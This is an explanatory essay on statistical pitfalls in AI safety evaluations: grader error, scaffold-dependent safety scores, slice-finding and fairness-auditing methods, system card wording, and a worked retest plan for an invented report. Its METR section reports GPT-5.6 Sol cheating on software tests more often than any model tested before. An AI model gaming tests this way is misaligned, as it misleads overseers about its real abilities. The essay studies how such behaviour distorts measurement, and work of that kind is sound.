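Automated graders also make more mistakes in some slices than in others. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had a second AI model re-grade a sample of 200 answers. The grades agreed 90% of the time overall, but agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level) was 0.95 for factual questions and only 0.49 for questions about whether a model refuses the right requests. A cruder grader that looks for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

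Retesting with new prompts can't correct a grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 8% of a new model's medical answers as harmful, perhaps because they are longer, and 1% of the old model's. Even if both models were harmless, the grader would flag about 8 answers from the new model and 1 from the old in a test with 100 prompts. A retest with 1,000 prompts would give about 80 and 10, which would look like proof of harm. To avoid this, people need to grade some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

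A model can also become unavailable before anyone finishes the retest. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Anthropic shut down both models worldwide in response to a US export control directive. It adds that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software.

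### Safety scores that change with the test

Gringras asked whether a model's safety scores still hold when a developer builds the model into a larger program, called a scaffold. Six models from February 2026 answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model works in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, gets a separate answer to each and combines the answers.

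The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusal and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in either direction, then analysed 60,112 answers:

| Scaffold | Change in safe answers, percentage points (95% interval) | Equivalent to direct use? |
|---|---|---|
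| ReAct | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | No |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold made the models less safe by a statistically significant amount, but the drop was smaller than the margin. The difference was less than one answer in 100, and a report that gave only the p-values would have made it look alarming.

The equivalence in the pooled results doesn't hold across the slices. On bias questions where the passage contained the answer, the multi-agent scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but the share of safe answers fell by 16.8 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the 2-point equivalence margin.

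Gringras also ran specification curves, with 18 analyses in the primary curve and 384 in an exploratory one. (The registered plan was for 1,000 to 2,000.) Map-reduce was significantly worse than direct use in all 18 primary analyses. The multi-agent result was much less stable. The main analysis found a small decline, but 74% of the exploratory analyses showed a significant improvement. Although the exploratory curve covered five models instead of six, either result alone would have made the question look more settled than it was.

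Part of the map-reduce decline came from the test's format. Most questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

This led Gringras to ask five of the models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, the format changed which model came first:

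| Model | Safe answers, multiple choice | Safe answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |

The reversal is itself an exploratory finding. Gringras fixed the design before collecting these answers, but only after seeing the main results. The test used 70 sycophancy questions, each asked through two set-ups. With questions as the sample, the change in the gap between these two models has a p-value of about 0.01. That figure is not corrected for the 50 combinations of model pair and benchmark in which a reversal could have appeared. The general effect of format on sycophancy is better supported, because all five models scored higher on open-ended questions. But an AI model graded those answers, while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so the difference in grading may explain some of the effect.

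Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

### Three values for one model

The scoring of a single behaviour can matter even more than the format. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

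| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The standard method has the advantage that METR chose it beforehand, but it treats a model that cheats as unable to do the task honestly, so it may understate the model's ability. Counting cheating as success may overstate it. A developer could defend the lowest figure to reassure readers or the highest to impress customers.

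Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated has the same fault as any slice defined by what happens after a study starts. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do, the remaining tasks are the ones that suit it. Discarding attempts also leaves too little data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks.

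METR still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Uncertainty about the time horizon doesn't weaken the separate finding about cheating.

### Searching for bad slices

Reviewers can look beyond the developer's categories. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a program that searches for groups of examples on which a model does badly. One test model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its average error score was 0.35 across 30,000 people, but 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates.

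Slice Finder starts with slices defined by one trait, such as "male", then adds traits one at a time. It reports a slice only if the model does worse there than on all the other examples, by a margin that is statistically significant and meets a minimum the user sets in standard deviations. It can also compare two models by searching for slices where the new model's errors exceed the old one's.

Slice Finder uses alpha-investing because nobody knows in advance how many slices it will test, which makes Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections poorly suited. It starts with an error allowance of, say, 0.05, uses some on each test and regains some with each discovery. This limits the expected number of false discoveries to a chosen fraction of the expected total number of discoveries.

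The method has two weaknesses for finding harm. First, it tests large slices first and risks its whole budget on each test, so an early non-significant result can leave nothing for testing a small slice with a severe problem. Second, it removes slices with small effects, then tests the rest on the same data. If a slice has 25 examples and the minimum effect is 0.4 standard deviations, the standard error is about 0.2. Any harmless slice that passes the effect-size check by luck is therefore at least two standard errors above zero and will be "significant". Each false discovery then increases the budget. Testing the remaining slices on fresh prompts avoids this second problem.

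Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish flagging a group from certifying it, which safety reports often confuse. Flagging a group means reporting that the model probably does worse there than some tolerance allows, while certifying it means declaring that the model does well enough. Because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, they control the family-wise error rate for certificates but only the false discovery rate for flags.

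One way to certify many groups at once is to draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and record the largest chance deviation in any group, adjusted for group size. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how large a margin the certificates need. Each new dataset contains all the overlapping groups, so the method accounts for the overlap and is less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

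One study tested a flagging method on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. It looked for groups in which the program wrongly labelled people high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average, with the false discovery rate set at 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. With a different measure, it flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

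Certifying a group requires much more data. In one simulation, the method certified only 15% of the groups it should have with 100 data points, and 71% with 1,600. A finding of "no significant harm in any category" in a safety report does not certify any of those categories.

Researchers are still refining the flagging step. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) keeps the Benjamini–Hochberg correction but calculates the p-values without assuming a particular distribution for the data. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports simulations in which a related method detects more real violations than ordinary t-tests, especially when the data are skewed. Counts of harmful answers are also skewed, because such answers are usually rare, but a reviewer can use an exact test for yes-or-no grades.

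### How system cards describe a bad slice

Developers publish most of their slice results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The categories usually stay the same from one model to the next, so a bad result rarely comes from a strictly unplanned slice. The result can still be unexpected, and nobody designs the evaluation to test for it specifically.

In its *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI reported fairly candidly that the model did worse than its predecessor on sexual content and self-harm. The self-harm result appeared in both single prompts and simulated conversations, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one test. OpenAI also found worse results for graphic violence and violent wrongdoing, but wrote that these "have low statistical significance". That could mean a p-value of 0.06 or 0.6, and readers need the counts to tell which.

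OpenAI added that online experiments with the model had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. This evidence is relevant because real users' messages differ from test prompts, but its weight depends on the number of such answers. If they appear in one conversation in 100,000, detecting a 50% increase with 80% power requires roughly 15 million conversations. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. That was a reasonable response to an uncertain signal, though a larger offline retest before release would have been quicker.

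For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used a better test. It gave both models the same prompts and applied McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts where one model fails and the other doesn't. But it called the models "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and sexual content. If only the new model fails on eight prompts and only the old model fails on two, the two-sided p-value is 0.11, so the models would count as comparable under OpenAI's wording even though the new one has four times as many failures that the other doesn't share.

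Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose four successive models give 10, 15, 20 and 25 harmful answers to 500 prompts. No model is significantly worse than the one before it, but the fourth is significantly worse than the first (p of about 0.01). GPT-5.5 Instant's baseline was GPT-5.3 Instant, which had already got worse on self-harm. A card should therefore also include an older, fixed baseline.

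In a September 2026 card, Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range for one of its harmful manipulation thresholds. It called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared too easy to distinguish strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons for doubt, but simulated targets would also make a low score doubtful, so a reviewer should check whether Anthropic had ever treated a low score on the same test as reassuring. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described "a few minor regressions", including in resistance to harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up. Calling them minor requires an interval showing how large they could be.

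### A full review of an invented report

Suppose a developer tests a new model and its predecessor on 40 slices of 100 prompts each. The models do equally well overall, but in one slice, questions about medicines, the new model gives nine harmful answers and the old one gives one. The developer had no particular concern about medicines. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.009. If the slices share no prompts, the chance that at least one of the 40 would look this extreme with no real difference is at most:

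1 − (1 − 0.0092)^40 = 31%

The true chance may be much lower, because rare events seldom produce such lopsided counts. It would be about 17% if both models answered 5% of prompts harmfully in every slice, and about 2% if they answered 2% harmfully. The reviewer should therefore ask for the counts in the other 39 slices.

The reviewer should next request the 200 answers in the medicines slice, with the models' names removed, and have someone qualified grade all of them, not just the nine harmful ones. The reviewer should also find out how many templates the prompts came from. If all nine came from one template, they are closer to one failure than to nine.

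If the grades are correct and the prompts are unrelated, the results establish that both models can give harmful answers, since even the old one gave one. But under the earlier assumptions that one slice in 50 is truly harmful and power is 30%, a p-value of 0.009 implies about a 13% chance that the new model is really worse. On the earlier ladder of responses, that justifies a retest and closer monitoring, but not a restriction.

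If the new model is not yet public, the developer should simply delay it until the retest is done, which costs a few days. If it is already in use, the developer should monitor conversations about medicines. For a harm ten times as serious, the ladder supports a temporary restriction at 5%, so the developer should send those questions to the old model in the meantime. Until the retest is finished, the report could read:

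> In one of 40 slices, the new model gave 9 harmful answers to 100 prompts and the old model gave 1 (one-sided p = 0.009; up to 0.31 after allowing for 40 slices). This is an exploratory finding and we are retesting it.

The retest needs a short plan, dated before anyone collects an answer:

- **Question:** does the new model give harmful answers about medicines more often than the old one?
- **Prompts:** 1,000 new ones, each with its own scenario, written by people who know the definition of the slice but have not seen the ten failures.
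- **Models:** both exact versions, run in the same week with the same settings and the same prompts.
- **Grading:** the original automated grader, with people checking every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote them.
- **Analysis:** the difference in harmful answers with a 95% interval, using only the new data.
- **Limit:** an increase of 2 percentage points, chosen by considering how serious the harm is.

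If the true rates are 3% and 1%, this retest has about 89% power. The original slice of 100 prompts had about 8%, even at the 0.05 threshold. The verdict depends on where the interval lies in relation to both zero and the limit:

| Harmful answers per 1,000 (new, old) | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) | Wording of the verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 12 | 5.8 (4.1 to 7.5) | "The new model is worse in this slice, by more than the limit." | Restrict use in the slice until a fix passes its own test |
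| 30, 12 | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.1) | "The new model is worse in this slice, possibly by more than the limit." | Restrict if the harm is serious, and measure the increase more precisely |
| 12, 2 | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | "The new model is slightly worse in this slice, but within the limit." | Publish the increase and keep monitoring |
| 24, 13 | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.3) | "The retest did not settle whether the new model is worse." | Keep monitoring and plan a larger test |
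| 14, 12 | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.2) | "The retest found no clear increase and ruled out one above the limit." | End the extra monitoring and keep both results on record |

If the retest has 89% power and a 2.5% false-alarm rate, a significant increase raises the probability that the harm is real from 13% to about 85%, and a non-significant result lowers it to about 2%. The report should estimate the harm from the retest's rates and cite the original 9% only as the reason for the retest.

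If the developer replaces the new model during the retest, the retest should continue on the version it started with for as long as anyone can still use it. The replacement needs its own 1,000 answers to the same prompts, unless the developer used those prompts to train it.
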